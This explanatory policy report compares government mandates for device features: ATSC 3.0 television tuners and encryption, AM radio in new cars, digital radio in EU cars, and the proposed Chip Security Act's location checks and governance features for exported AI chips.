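The two standards use the same 6-megahertz channels but send information differently. A 1.0 station varies a single radio wave among eight levels and usually compresses its video with MPEG-2, a method from the 1990s. A 3.0 station spreads its data across thousands of narrow waves, uses newer compression, and packages the data as internet services do. The chip that turns a 1.0 signal into bits cannot do so with a 3.0 signal, so the owner of an older set needs a converter or a new television to watch 3.0 broadcasts.

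Broadcasters say ATSC 3.0 will bring sharper pictures, better sound and emergency alerts aimed at particular neighborhoods. It would also let them sell data services over the air. Gray, a large station owner, has cited an estimate that such services could bring in $8.7 billion a year.

Each station received a second channel for the earlier change to digital, but there are no spare channels for the change to ATSC 3.0. When the FCC authorized 3.0 in 2017, it made the change voluntary but required adopting stations to keep their main program available in 1.0. A station cannot send both from one transmitter on one channel, so stations in the same city have to share. One of them typically broadcasts several stations' programs in 3.0 while its partners carry its 1.0 program. The FCC's *Authorizing Permissive Use of the "Next Generation" Broadcast Television Standard* (2025) explains that sharing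 channels leaves each station too little room for most of the new features.

The 3.0 signal has spread much faster than the receivers for it. About 76 percent of households were within reach of a signal by July 2026, according to Butts (2026), in *NAB*. But through 2024, companies had sold only about 14 million 3.0 sets and 300,000 converters, and the country has 125 million television households. Even if every device had gone to a different home, about 11 percent of those households would have had one.

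### The case for a tuner rule and a fixed date

In February 2025 the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) asked the FCC to require full-power stations to stop ATSC 1.0 broadcasts in February 2028 in the 55 largest markets and in February 2030 elsewhere. It also asked the FCC to require an ATSC 3.0 tuner in every new television receiver under the 1962 All-Channel Receiver Act.

NAB describes a "cycle of hesitation" much like the UHF deadlock. Manufacturers are waiting for buyers to want 3.0, while buyers are waiting for something they cannot get on 1.0. Stations cannot offer much of that until they stop using channel space for 1.0, which they are reluctant to do while so few viewers have 3.0 receivers. At a conference on December 2, 2026, Gray's Rob Folliard said it was difficult to get manufacturers to commit to 3.0 equipment without a "hard sunset date" (Tayloe and Daneman 2026, in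 *Carr*).

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), which represents set makers, opposes a tuner requirement. It told the FCC that a requirement would impose costs on the whole video market to benefit the minority who still use antennas. CTA expects more than half of the televisions sold each year to have ATSC 3.0 tuners by 2028 anyway. That growth would weaken the case for a requirement but also lower its cost, because manufacturers would have to change fewer sets. Even then, up to half of buyers in early 2028 would get a new television that could not receive ATSC 3.0, at the time when NAB wanted ATSC 1.0 broadcasts to end in the largest cities.

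CTA's evidence on cost comes from a survey of six 55-inch sets at one retailer. Excluding two higher-end models, the average price was $520 with a 1.0 tuner and $600 with a 3.0 tuner. At that $80 difference, adding 3.0 tuners to 10 million sets would cost buyers $800 million. The sample is tiny, and the more expensive sets may have been better in other ways, so $80 is a poor estimate of the tuner's cost. NAB expects mass production to lower the tuner's price, as it did for digital tuners after 2004.

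Even so, converter boxes may be cheaper for most households. In April 2026 Pearl TV, a broadcasters' group, began developing boxes that could sell for less than $60. If they reach that price and a built-in tuner really adds $80 to the price of a set, boxes would be cheaper even if every buyer used an antenna. If only one set in five depended on an antenna, a built-in tuner would have to add less than $12 to be cheaper overall, because only one $60 box would be needed for every five sets. But buyers who don't know about the change won't buy a box until they lose their picture.

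Manufacturers also worry about patents. LG, one of the largest television makers in the United States, stopped including 3.0 tuners because of a patent lawsuit, according to *ATSC 3.0 is coming* (2025). The FCC has said that holders of 3.0 patents promised to license them on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, but that promise binds only those who made it. Requiring the tuners would strengthen the position of any patent holder who made no such promise, because manufacturers could no longer leave the tuner out, as LG did.

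The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) argues that broadcasters should have to persuade the public that ATSC 3.0 is worth buying. It adds that some people may reasonably prefer a cheaper screen with no broadcast tuner. A tuner rule under the 1962 Act would not cover such a screen, so they could still buy one.

### Low-power stations

Broadcasters disagree about whom a deadline should cover. Sinclair, another large station owner, wants a coordinated nationwide shutdown that would include low-power stations, which NAB's petition had recommended leaving out. There are about 1,760 of these stations, plus 397 "Class A" stations, which are low-power stations with extra protection from interference. Their association told the FCC in the fall of 2026 that it strongly opposed any such requirement, according to *LPTV Advocates Continue to Push for Voluntary 1.0 Shutdown* (Butts, 2026).

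Some low-power broadcasters want to use 5G Broadcast, a standard from the mobile phone industry, instead of either television standard. In August 2026 two companies asked the FCC to let low-power stations adopt it. Butts (2026) noted in *LPTV Advocates Petition FCC for Voluntary 5G Broadcasts* that Frank Copsidas, who leads the effort and chairs the low-power association, also founded two companies that are developing the technology. Under the proposal, each station would have to keep at least one free video channel and use half of its remaining capacity for public safety.

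A tuner rule could hurt stations that stay on ATSC 1.0. NAB's proposal would let manufacturers drop the 1.0 tuner once all full-power and Class A stations had left that standard, and the FCC has asked whether manufacturers should be free to include only a 1.0 or only a 3.0 tuner. If new sets lacked a 1.0 tuner, a low-power station still broadcasting in 1.0 would lose viewers as people replaced their sets.

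### What the FCC has decided

In October 2025 the FCC responded to NAB with a notice of proposed rules. It proposed to let each station decide when to leave ATSC 1.0, but only asked questions about a tuner requirement and a final date. The law firm alert *FCC Tees Up Next Gen TV Transition for October Open Meeting* (2025) described the draft as omitting the mandatory deadline that many broadcasters had lobbied for.

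| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Must a 3.0 station keep its main program on 1.0? | Yes, under the 2017 rules; the FCC has proposed to end this |
| Must the 1.0 and 3.0 versions be substantially the same? | Yes, until July 2027; the FCC has proposed to end this sooner |
| Must new sets receive 3.0? | No; the FCC has asked whether they should |
| Is there a date for ending 1.0? | No; the FCC has asked whether to set one |
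| Are there special rules for encrypting 3.0 programs? | No; the FCC has asked whether to adopt some |

The 2003 ruling on digital tuners would probably also support a requirement for ATSC 3.0 tuners. The FCC has asked whether to apply a requirement to large televisions first, as it did in 2004, and whether Congress would have to pay for converters, as it did with coupons during the digital transition.

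If the FCC adopts its proposals without a tuner rule, people with ATSC 1.0 sets could lose stations one at a time. The FCC thinks stations are unlikely to drop 1.0 too soon, because advertising supplies 53 percent of their revenue and a station that drops its 1.0 viewers loses advertisers. That gives stations good reason to be cautious today, but a group representing cable and satellite companies warned that some might switch early if data services became more profitable than television. Gray replied that data would supplement broadcasting rather than replace it.

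FCC chairman Brendan Carr did not commit to any of this at the December conference. Tayloe and Daneman reported that he was not "all in" on ATSC 3.0, 5G Broadcast, an auction of broadcasters' frequencies or leaving things as they are. He said the future of those frequencies would come before the agency in 2027. Butts had already judged that NAB's proposed deadlines were highly unlikely to hold.

### Czarnecki's game-theory analysis

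In September 2026 Edward Czarnecki sent the FCC an analysis of the deadlock using game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. He is a vice president of an emergency-alert equipment company and a board member of the organization that wrote the ATSC 3.0 standard, but he filed as an individual. The players in his analysis are broadcasters, manufacturers, consumers and regulators. Winslow (2026) reports in *Edward Czarnecki Uses Game Theory to Assess ATSC 3.0 Transition Policies* that Czarnecki compared transitions with no required date, a nearer target date and a later one. He concluded that having no date was "the policy structure least able to address the coordination problem".

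An invented two-player example shows why a date might matter. A set maker and a group of stations each decide whether to commit to ATSC 3.0. If both commit, each gains $3 million. If only one commits, it loses $2 million. A player that waits neither gains nor loses money.

| Maker's result | Stations commit | Stations wait |
|---|---|---|
| Maker adds 3.0 tuners | +$3 million | –$2 million |
| Maker waits | $0 | $0 |

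Both outcomes in which the two sides make the same choice are Nash equilibria, because neither side can do better by changing alone. The two sides can therefore stay at zero even though both would prefer to switch together.

If the maker thinks the stations will commit with probability *p*, its expected gain from adding tuners is 3*p* – 2(1 – *p*) million dollars, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.4. With no date, *p* might be 0.2, for an expected loss of $1 million from adding tuners. A date that raised *p* to 0.8 would give an expected gain of $2 million. But if the maker expected the FCC to postpone the date, *p* might rise only to 0.3, and the maker would still wait.

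The ten set makers in the UHF example needed a binding rule, but here a believable date for the stations' switch is enough, because the maker wants to add tuners once it expects that switch. Real manufacturers would still have to worry about rivals. Even with a firm date, a company could sell a cheaper 1.0-only set to shoppers who had not heard of the change.

The example assumes that switching together is better than staying put, which is the main point in dispute. If the two sides would each lose $1 million by switching together, a firm date would force them to take that loss. The example also leaves out viewers, who would have to pay for new equipment. Czarnecki's conclusion is itself conditional on broadcast television continuing to serve important public purposes and on 3.0 being able to credibly preserve or expand them. The argument is good evidence that voluntary change could stall,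 but it cannot show that 3.0 is worth the cost or that the FCC needs a tuner rule as well as a date.

### When the right tuner shows no picture

When a station encrypts its program, only a device with the right digital key can unscramble it. Without the key, a 3.0 tuner can select the channel and recover every bit of data, but the receiver can't show the program.

A private company, the ATSC 3.0 Security Authority (A3SA), runs the system of encryption keys. The big networks and Pearl TV founded it, and it uses technology from Google. A3SA says encryption protects programs from piracy, gives viewers the same security as internet services, and will allow "future monetization opportunities".

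The best-known device without a key is SiliconDust's HDHomeRun, which sends programs from one antenna to several screens around a home. In October 2020, the company's 3.0 model became the first such receiver that consumers could buy. Stations later began encrypting programs they had sent without encryption, and HDHomeRun owners lost access to them. Kurz (2026), in *SiliconDust Continues Push for Dropping 3.0 Encryption During Nationwide EAS Test*, attributed the loss to A3SA's refusal to certify the device. Pearl TV said the box used a chip from a subsidiary of Huawei, which the FCC considers a security threat, and lacked a required license from Google. SiliconDust answered that no such license was required and called these "invented rules" that appeared months after it had completed other certifications.

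A3SA told the FCC in June 2026 that every ATSC 3.0 television then in production could decrypt programs (Winslow, 2026, *A3SA Disputes Weigel Assertions that NextGen TV Threatens EAS*). But the industry's "NEXTGEN TV" logo does not guarantee that a television can do this, because a separate program tests for decryption. Consumer groups say that the licenses usually last 10 or 30 years, so a device could stop working when its license expires.

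Encryption would matter more under a tuner requirement, because everyone who bought a set would have to buy the tuner, while A3SA, a company founded by broadcasters, would decide which devices could use it fully. The FCC has asked whether a set that cannot show encrypted programs is "adequately receiving" them, as the 1962 Act requires. It could require every set to decrypt, but then every manufacturer would need A3SA's approval. It could instead forbid stations to encrypt their free programs, which would be simpler for manufacturers and viewers but would give up whatever protection encryption offers against piracy. Public Knowledge (2026) and other consumer groups object to turning public frequencies into a "walled garden" controlled by powerful companies, though they do not oppose 3.0 itself.

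Ending ATSC 1.0 broadcasts could also take away viewers' right to record. A3SA's rules let people make unlimited copies of an encrypted broadcast and skip the advertisements, but only while the station also broadcasts the program in 1.0. The FCC has asked whether to make these protections permanent, and NAB has said it would not object.

A related system can block stations rather than viewers. Each 3.0 station is supposed to sign its signal with a digital certificate to prove that the signal is genuine. On a future date that A3SA calls "high noon", receivers will reject unsigned signals or show an error message. Weigel Broadcasting, a station owner, says that A3SA has made itself the only practical source of certificates and that it claims the power to revoke them. The basic certificate costs about $1,000 a year, which is trivial for a large station but more of a burden for a small one.

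Weigel also told the FCC that tests had found problems with emergency alerts on ATSC 3.0. A3SA blamed the makers of the two devices tested. Two devices are too few to show how common the problem is, but people who own them are affected whoever is at fault. SiliconDust then asked stations to turn off encryption for the nationwide alert test on November 17, 2026. NAB objected that this would defeat the test's purpose of checking the whole system from the sender to the public. The objection was reasonable, since a test without encryption would not have revealed which receivers failed because of it.

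### AM radio in new cars

Emergency alerts are also the main argument for the AM Radio for Every Vehicle Act. AM signals travel far, and a car radio keeps working when the power, the internet or the mobile network fails. NAB president Curtis LeGeyt said that millions of Americans rely on AM for "lifesaving emergency information" (TALKERS, *AM Radio Act Passes in the House*, 2026). The bill would direct the Department of Transportation to require AM radio in all new passenger vehicles at no extra charge.

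Carmakers dispute that AM is still relevant, according to Hughes's *Baseball Fans Rejoice, AM Radio For Every Vehicle Act Passes House* (2026). Makers of electric cars also object because electric motors and their power circuits give off radio noise that drivers hear as buzzing on AM. Media Confidential's *CBO Estimates Low Cost Impact for AM Radio for Every Vehicle Act* (2025) reported that carmakers had warned of high shielding costs.

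The Congressional Budget Office (2025) counted the bill as a mandate on private companies but expected the cost to be small. Radio World reported that the office expected the bill to affect 2 million to 2.5 million electric vehicles a year. Most of these already have FM radios, so the office assumed that carmakers would mainly need new software and small changes to parts. It put the total cost at "several millions of dollars" a year. If the total were $5 million, the cost would be $2 to $2.50 per vehicle.

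The carmakers and the budget office may have been estimating the cost of different radios. Software and minor parts can let a driver tune to an AM station, but they may not remove the buzz. If the department required clear reception, carmakers might need the shielding after all. Federal law treats such a mandate as expensive when it costs more than $214 million a year, according to Radio Ink's *AM Radio Mandate Would Cost Automakers Little, Says CBO Again*. Even with shielding, the cost would have to reach roughly $86 to $107 per vehicle to pass that threshold.

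A low cost does not prove that the rule is necessary. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Understanding the Call for an AM Radio Mandate* expressed doubt that anything other than emergency alerts could justify a rule for every car. It raised the possibility that people who valued AM programs could buy non-electric cars instead. That argument will weaken as electric cars gain market share.

Committees in both chambers approved versions of the bill in 2025. The House passed it by voice vote on September 15, 2026 (Coppernoll, 2026, *The U.S. House of Representatives overwhelmingly passed the "AM Radio for Every Vehicle" Act*). It then went to the Senate, which had few working days left before the midterm elections (Coats, 2026, *US House Passes AM Radio For Every Vehicle Act*). If both chambers have not passed the bill when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters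 will have to reintroduce it.

### Digital radio in European cars

The European rule is part of the European Electronic Communications Code, a directive the EU adopted in 2018. Since December 21, 2020, the rule has required any radio built into a new passenger vehicle for sale or rent in the EU to be able to receive digital broadcasts from ground transmitters. It does not require a car to have a radio, so a carmaker could avoid it by leaving the radio out, much as Vizio avoided the American tuner rule. The rule also does not set a date for ending FM.

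The EU rule very probably put digital radios into many cars that would otherwise have had only FM, at least in countries where digital radio was still uncommon. It is harder to say whether people listen to more digital radio as a result, because some countries were already switching to it. Most new cars in Britain had digital radios before the rule began, and Norway, which is outside the EU, ended national FM broadcasts in 2017. A good test would compare in-car listening in countries where digital radios were already standard in 2020 with in-car listening in countries where they were still rare.

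### Starting, replacing and preserving a service

The three measures depend on the installed base in different ways:

| Measure | Purpose | Devices already in use | Older service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 tuners and an end date for 1.0 | Replace a standard | Few can receive 3.0 | 1.0 would end |
| AM radio in new cars | Preserve a service | Most cars can receive AM | AM is the older service |
| Digital reception in new car radios | Spread a newer service | Varied widely by country in 2020 | FM can continue |

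The European rule has the same weakness as the UHF requirement, since it reaches listeners only as fast as they replace their cars. But a slow start does little harm because FM can continue. NAB's plan for 3.0 would be riskier because anyone without a 3.0 receiver would lose full-power stations on the final date. The plan therefore needs cheap converters as much as it needs tuners in new sets.

The AM bill has the easiest task because the stations are on the air and most cars can already receive them. It only has to stop carmakers from removing a part that costs a few dollars, not break a deadlock. Delay would make the task harder, since cars sold without AM will stay on the road for years, whatever Congress requires later. However, the bill does nothing to keep AM stations in business, and a required radio will be of little use in an emergency if the local station has closed.

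## Proposals to require governance features in every AI chip

Companies train and run advanced AI models on thousands of specialized chips, most designed by the American company Nvidia. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful ones to China, but smugglers can buy them where the sale is legal and send them on to China. The Chip Security Act would enable exporters to show that chips sold abroad have stayed out of forbidden countries. In early December 2026, Congress was close to adding it to the annual defense bill. Researchers have proposed going further, with features that would limit how a chip works or record what it computes.

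### What the Chip Security Act would require

The first version of the Chip Security Act, introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, was much like a tuner rule. It would have required that, within 180 days of enactment, every covered chip include a means of verifying its location. By July, a marked-up draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), had extended the deadline to a year. It also changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", which would allow safeguards outside the chip.

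Michigan congressman Huizenga (2026) proposed a version for the House defense bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which lists several acceptable methods. Inspectors could periodically visit the data center or count its chips. A trusted company, normally one headquartered in the United States, could certify that it still controlled all the chips. A chip could answer timed signals from a server in a known place. The Commerce Department could also approve other methods that show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country.

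If Commerce chose inspections, a chip could satisfy the law without any new feature. The text does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes for location checks or a "kill switch" that could disable a chip, but it does not expressly forbid them.

The rule would cover powerful data center chips that are already under export controls, and computers that contain them. It would exclude ordinary processors, network switches and anything not designed or marketed for data centers. It would apply to exports, later shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country, but not to chips in the United States. Companies that only manufacture other companies' designs, such as Taiwan's TSMC, would have no duties under the rule. The forbidden destinations would be countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others that the Commerce Department adds.

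Huizenga's version sets these deadlines:

| Step | Time after enactment | If enacted on December 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on possible methods | 210 days | Late July 2027 |
| Proposed rule | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
| Final rule and basic requirement | 1 year | End of 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger methods | 2 years | End of 2028 |
| Last date to require methods from that assessment | About 4 years | End of 2030 |

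In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, thinks this is far too slow given how fast AI is advancing. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance, so an operator could prepare for them, and points out that nuclear inspectors make surprise visits for this reason.

The bill also became weaker between March and June 2026. The March text, which Rehman quotes, required the final rule to make companies tell Commerce whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden countries. Under the June text, the rule "may" include this duty. If it doesn't, Commerce might never hear of a failed check. Both versions let Commerce keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, but neither requires one.

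### Progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act in March 2026. In July, Senate leaders planned to include it in a package of changes to the defense bill, with two other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to one has a much better chance of becoming law than it would alone. The House passed its defense bill on July 22 by only 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*.

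Opponents wanted to keep the chip measures out. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) argued that Congress could protect American technology without harming the chip industry. But on December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding all three bills. In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so Scott's approval was the last one needed. The combined text was expected within days. It could still differ from the June version, and both chambers would have to pass it.

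### What a signal's delay shows about location

In a timed check, a trusted server in a known place sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, which shows the server which chip answered, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Nothing travels through optical fiber faster than about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so:

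greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the signal travels through fiber, a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. Light travels about 300 kilometers per millisecond through air, so a regulator who did not want to assume fiber would use 1,500 kilometers.

Suppose an exporter has sold chips to a data center in Singapore and keeps a server nearby. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometers away, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to the server by fiber. If a chip replies in 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 kilometers of the server and cannot be in China.

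A slow reply shows much less about a chip's location than a fast one. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to reply could be 4,000 kilometers away or in the next building on a busy network. The check can confirm that a chip is near a permitted place but cannot prove that it is in a forbidden one. It also works best far from borders, because if the server is 200 kilometers from a forbidden country, only replies within 2 milliseconds rule that country out.

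Using more servers narrows the area where the chip could be. If two servers 1,500 kilometers apart each get a reply in 8 milliseconds, the chip must be within 800 kilometers of both, which leaves an area about 100 kilometers wide and 560 long.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance adds only about a third of a millisecond to the round trip, so small equipment delays matter. The method can't reliably tell neighboring data centers apart, but export rules depend mainly on which country a chip is in.

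A more serious limit is that a chip's location does not identify its user. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip will pass every location check. The Commerce Department addressed this separately in November 2026 with rules on remote access. The rules also require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

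Failed checks would also need investigation. In a hypothetical case, an exporter has 50,000 chips abroad, and smugglers have taken 500 of them to China. The check fails for 95 percent of the smuggled chips, or 475, and for 2 percent of the other 49,500, or 990, because of repairs and network faults. The check still cuts the number of chips to investigate from 50,000 to 1,465, but only about a third of those were smuggled. The June text allows for failures unrelated to smuggling by giving companies reasonable time to repair a faulty mechanism before they would have to report it.

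### Features that would do more than report a location

Brass and Aarne, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed timed checks in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). Other researchers have looked for ways to control what happens after a chip reaches a permitted buyer.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, proposed a secure module on each AI chip that could enforce conditions on its use. The paper noted that many chips already contain much of the needed technology, because companies use it to protect data and software. It also warned that these features would need strengthening before governments could rely on them against determined attackers.

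*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., RAND, 2024) examines two designs. With "offline licensing", a chip could do a limited amount of work before needing a new license. With a "fixed set", a chip could exchange data at high speed only with a set group of other chips. The fixed set would make it harder to combine many small purchases into a supercomputer able to train a leading model, while leaving each chip useful for smaller jobs.

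*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to verify compliance with rules on AI training, including rules that countries might agree between them. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model in their memory. Inspectors could collect records from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that the records came from a permitted training run.

| Feature | What it would control or reveal | Place in the June 2026 text |
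|---|---|---|
| Timed location check | Roughly where a chip is | One of several accepted methods |
| Offline licensing | How long a chip works without renewal | Commerce has no instruction to require it |
| Fixed set | How many chips a user can combine | Commerce has no instruction to require it |
| Training records | Which models a chip has trained | Outside the bill's purpose |

The Act would therefore require much less than the research proposals would. Even if it fully succeeded, it would keep chips out of certain countries but would not limit what anyone else did with them.

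### The case for tracking

AI chips are being smuggled into China, though nobody knows how many. Grunewald and Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached the country illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

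*Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) cited a markup of $2.8 million to explain why buyers take the risk. That figure must refer to a large system, since a single chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

Exporters now rely heavily on what buyers tell them. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* argues that smugglers succeed because exporters cannot compare a chip's stated destination with its real location. GeoComply sells location checks and would gain from a requirement, but the argument is sound, because an exporter would learn more from even an imperfect check than from a shipping document that nobody looks at again.

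### Nvidia's objections and its own software

In August 2025, Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, set out the company's main objection in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that any built-in way to control or disable a chip from outside would give hackers something to attack. He compared such proposals to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read messages and turned out to have security flaws.

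This is a strong objection to offline licensing, since an attacker who gained control of the licenses might shut down data centers around the world. It applies less to a timed check, which works without the power to switch anything off. But any software that answers outside messages can contain flaws, and a list of every advanced chip's location and user would be valuable to spies and thieves. The June text requires Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it considers stronger methods, and to allow for foreign privacy laws.

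The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, raised a different objection in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia had told him otherwise in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Foster recalled the company's reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's questions, so Foster is the only source for this claim.

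Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, free software that lets customers monitor their chips and verify the chips' locations. On November 30, 2026, it said it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that this was a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The system assesses location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

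Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, fewer than Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate for the number smuggled in 2024. Nvidia did not say when neoclouds would have to comply, which chips the requirement covered or what would happen to those that refused. It could also relax the requirement at any time. A law would be harder to abandon and would also bind AMD and other American exporters.

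Some customers already find the controls burdensome. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a computer company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He was still willing to use Nvidia's software if it helped them get chips.

The Chinese government has objected more strongly. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market, citing American calls for tracking. A year later, when senators moved to add the three bills to the defense bill, Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China wants its companies to have the chips, so its objections are not neutral. But they could persuade buyers elsewhere, and Chinese chip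 makers such as Huawei stand to gain if customers distrust American chips.

### Would a common rule protect a company that goes first?

Chip companies face a problem like that of a television maker that added a UHF tuner when its competitors did not, though the chip feature is cheap. Nvidia gives its software away, but it risks losing customers who dislike being monitored or don't want the extra work. If only Nvidia required monitoring, those customers could buy from AMD, and the Act would remove that option.

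An American mandate would not stop foreign customers from buying Huawei's chips instead. Congress could protect American television makers from foreign competition by applying the 1962 Act to imports, because the customers were in the United States. The customers for exported chips are in countries such as Malaysia, where American law cannot make a Chinese company add governance features. Huawei could therefore gain customers, like the one holdout among the ten television makers in the earlier example.

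How much this matters depends on whether Huawei can supply enough good chips. If it can't, most buyers will accept tracking to get American ones. In case it can, the June text includes a waiver clause, which the 1962 Act did not need. Commerce could waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness, enough untracked foreign chips were available and its other export powers had failed to solve the problem. It would have to send Congress a detailed numerical analysis 30 days beforehand.

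A common rule also can't replace sales that depend on smuggling. Television makers could hope that better UHF stations would eventually increase sales, whereas a tracking rule that works removes some of a chip company's end customers. While chips are scarce, the company can sell those chips to other buyers and lose little. If supply catches up with demand, it will have a financial reason to prefer weak checks.

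### Does the feature become more useful as it spreads?

A UHF tuner became more valuable to its owner as other people bought UHF tuners, but a data center in Singapore gains nothing when one in Brazil installs the same location-check software.

Buyers can still benefit in other ways, because the software helps them keep track of expensive equipment and could help them get permission to buy more. The June text tells Commerce to consider looser export controls for chips with security mechanisms. That is a real incentive, as Rudometkin's answer suggests. But the government has to keep offering it, whereas UHF stations kept broadcasting to people's tuners without any such reward.

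The government, on the other hand, does gain as coverage spreads. If half of all exported chips have location checks, smugglers can buy the other half, and total smuggling may hardly fall. Shavit's proposal has the same problem, since it would work only if governments also tracked the chip supply well enough to stop anyone from building a large hidden stock. This is a better argument for universal coverage than the FCC had for television, because a UHF tuner was useful to a family near a good station even if most other homes had none.

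### Users with a reason to disable it

Most people who did not want a tuner ignored it, since they had already paid for it and it did them no harm. Mandated tuners therefore only had to work for owners who used them as intended.

The biggest difference between AI chips and televisions is that a smuggler would want to stop a chip's location check from working. Voltgrid News reported a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. Television history shows that a government can get a feature into nearly every new device, but it does not show whether the feature will withstand attack. Electronic tags for offenders or electricity meters might be better precedents, since some of the people who have them would gain by tampering with them.

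An imperfect check could still reduce smuggling if defeating it cost more than the smuggled chips were worth, or if attempts to tamper with it were easy to notice. Under the June text, Commerce would estimate the cost of defeating the stronger methods on a large scale. That estimate would be more useful than a count of how many chips have the feature, but it would have to be updated because the price smugglers can get for a chip changes.

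### Who decides whether it works well enough?

The FCC could measure a tuner's noise in a laboratory, and it set a limit in decibels. The June text requires "reliable verification" but does not specify how accurate checks must be, how often they must occur or how many failures are acceptable. Commerce would decide these points after consulting chip companies, security experts and others.

Commerce could require only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act became law. This limit is close to the appeals court's 1980 ruling, which restricted the FCC's tuner standards to existing technology, but it is stricter in one respect because it fixes the date. For the basic requirement, Commerce could not consider techniques that became feasible in the year before its final rule, though it could consider them later when it assessed stronger methods.

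By this standard, some form of location check is ready, since Nvidia already offers one through Fleet Intelligence. But Fleet Intelligence depends on signed reports that, according to Voltgrid News, work only on Nvidia's two newest families of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For older chips, Commerce might have to accept inspections or a weaker software check.

Judge Wald, dissenting in that case, worried that such a limit rewards companies for holding back. The contrast between the industry's public statements and Foster's account raises the same worry. Nvidia's announcement in November made it harder for Nvidia or its rivals to claim that tracking was impossible. It also gave Nvidia an advantage if Commerce uses Fleet Intelligence as its model, much as Zenith expected royalties from digital tuners. Commerce could reduce that advantage by setting a required result, such as a maximum distance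 and a number of checks per month, and letting each company choose how to achieve it.

### Foreign makers, domestic sales and chips already sold

| | Television tuner rules | Chip Security Act, June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Sales within the United States | Covered if the set crossed a state line | Not covered |
| Imports | Covered | Not covered |
| Exports | Not covered | Covered |
| Foreign companies' products sold abroad | Not covered | Covered only if US export law applies to them |
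| Devices already in use | Not covered | Covered if later moved between countries or transferred within one |

Leaving out domestic chips avoids imposing costs on American data centers, whose chips are the least likely to be in a forbidden country. But a thief or dishonest buyer could take an untracked chip out of the United States, and would not add a location check before doing so. Companies may include the software in all their chips anyway if that is simpler than making two versions, but the Act would not require it.

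Chips already abroad are a smaller obstacle than old televisions were, because a company can update many AI chips with software, while adding a UHF tuner to a 1962 television took new hardware. The June text would not require such an update for a chip that stays in the same place with the same owner, but Nvidia could make it a condition of further sales. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described a similar policy that required cloud companies to join Nvidia's monitoring program to become official partners.

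New chips also replace old ones faster than new televisions replace old sets. In the invented television example, a rule on new sets reached fewer than a tenth of all sets in its first year. If chip output doubled every year, one year's production would equal about half of all the chips ever made. Growth will not be that regular, but delaying the rule by a year could leave a very large number of recent chips without a check.

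### What counts as an AI chip?

The FCC had trouble deciding how to treat screens that could receive television but were not meant for it. Chips pose the same problem, because the chips that run AI models developed from chips that draw graphics for video games, and some products do both well.

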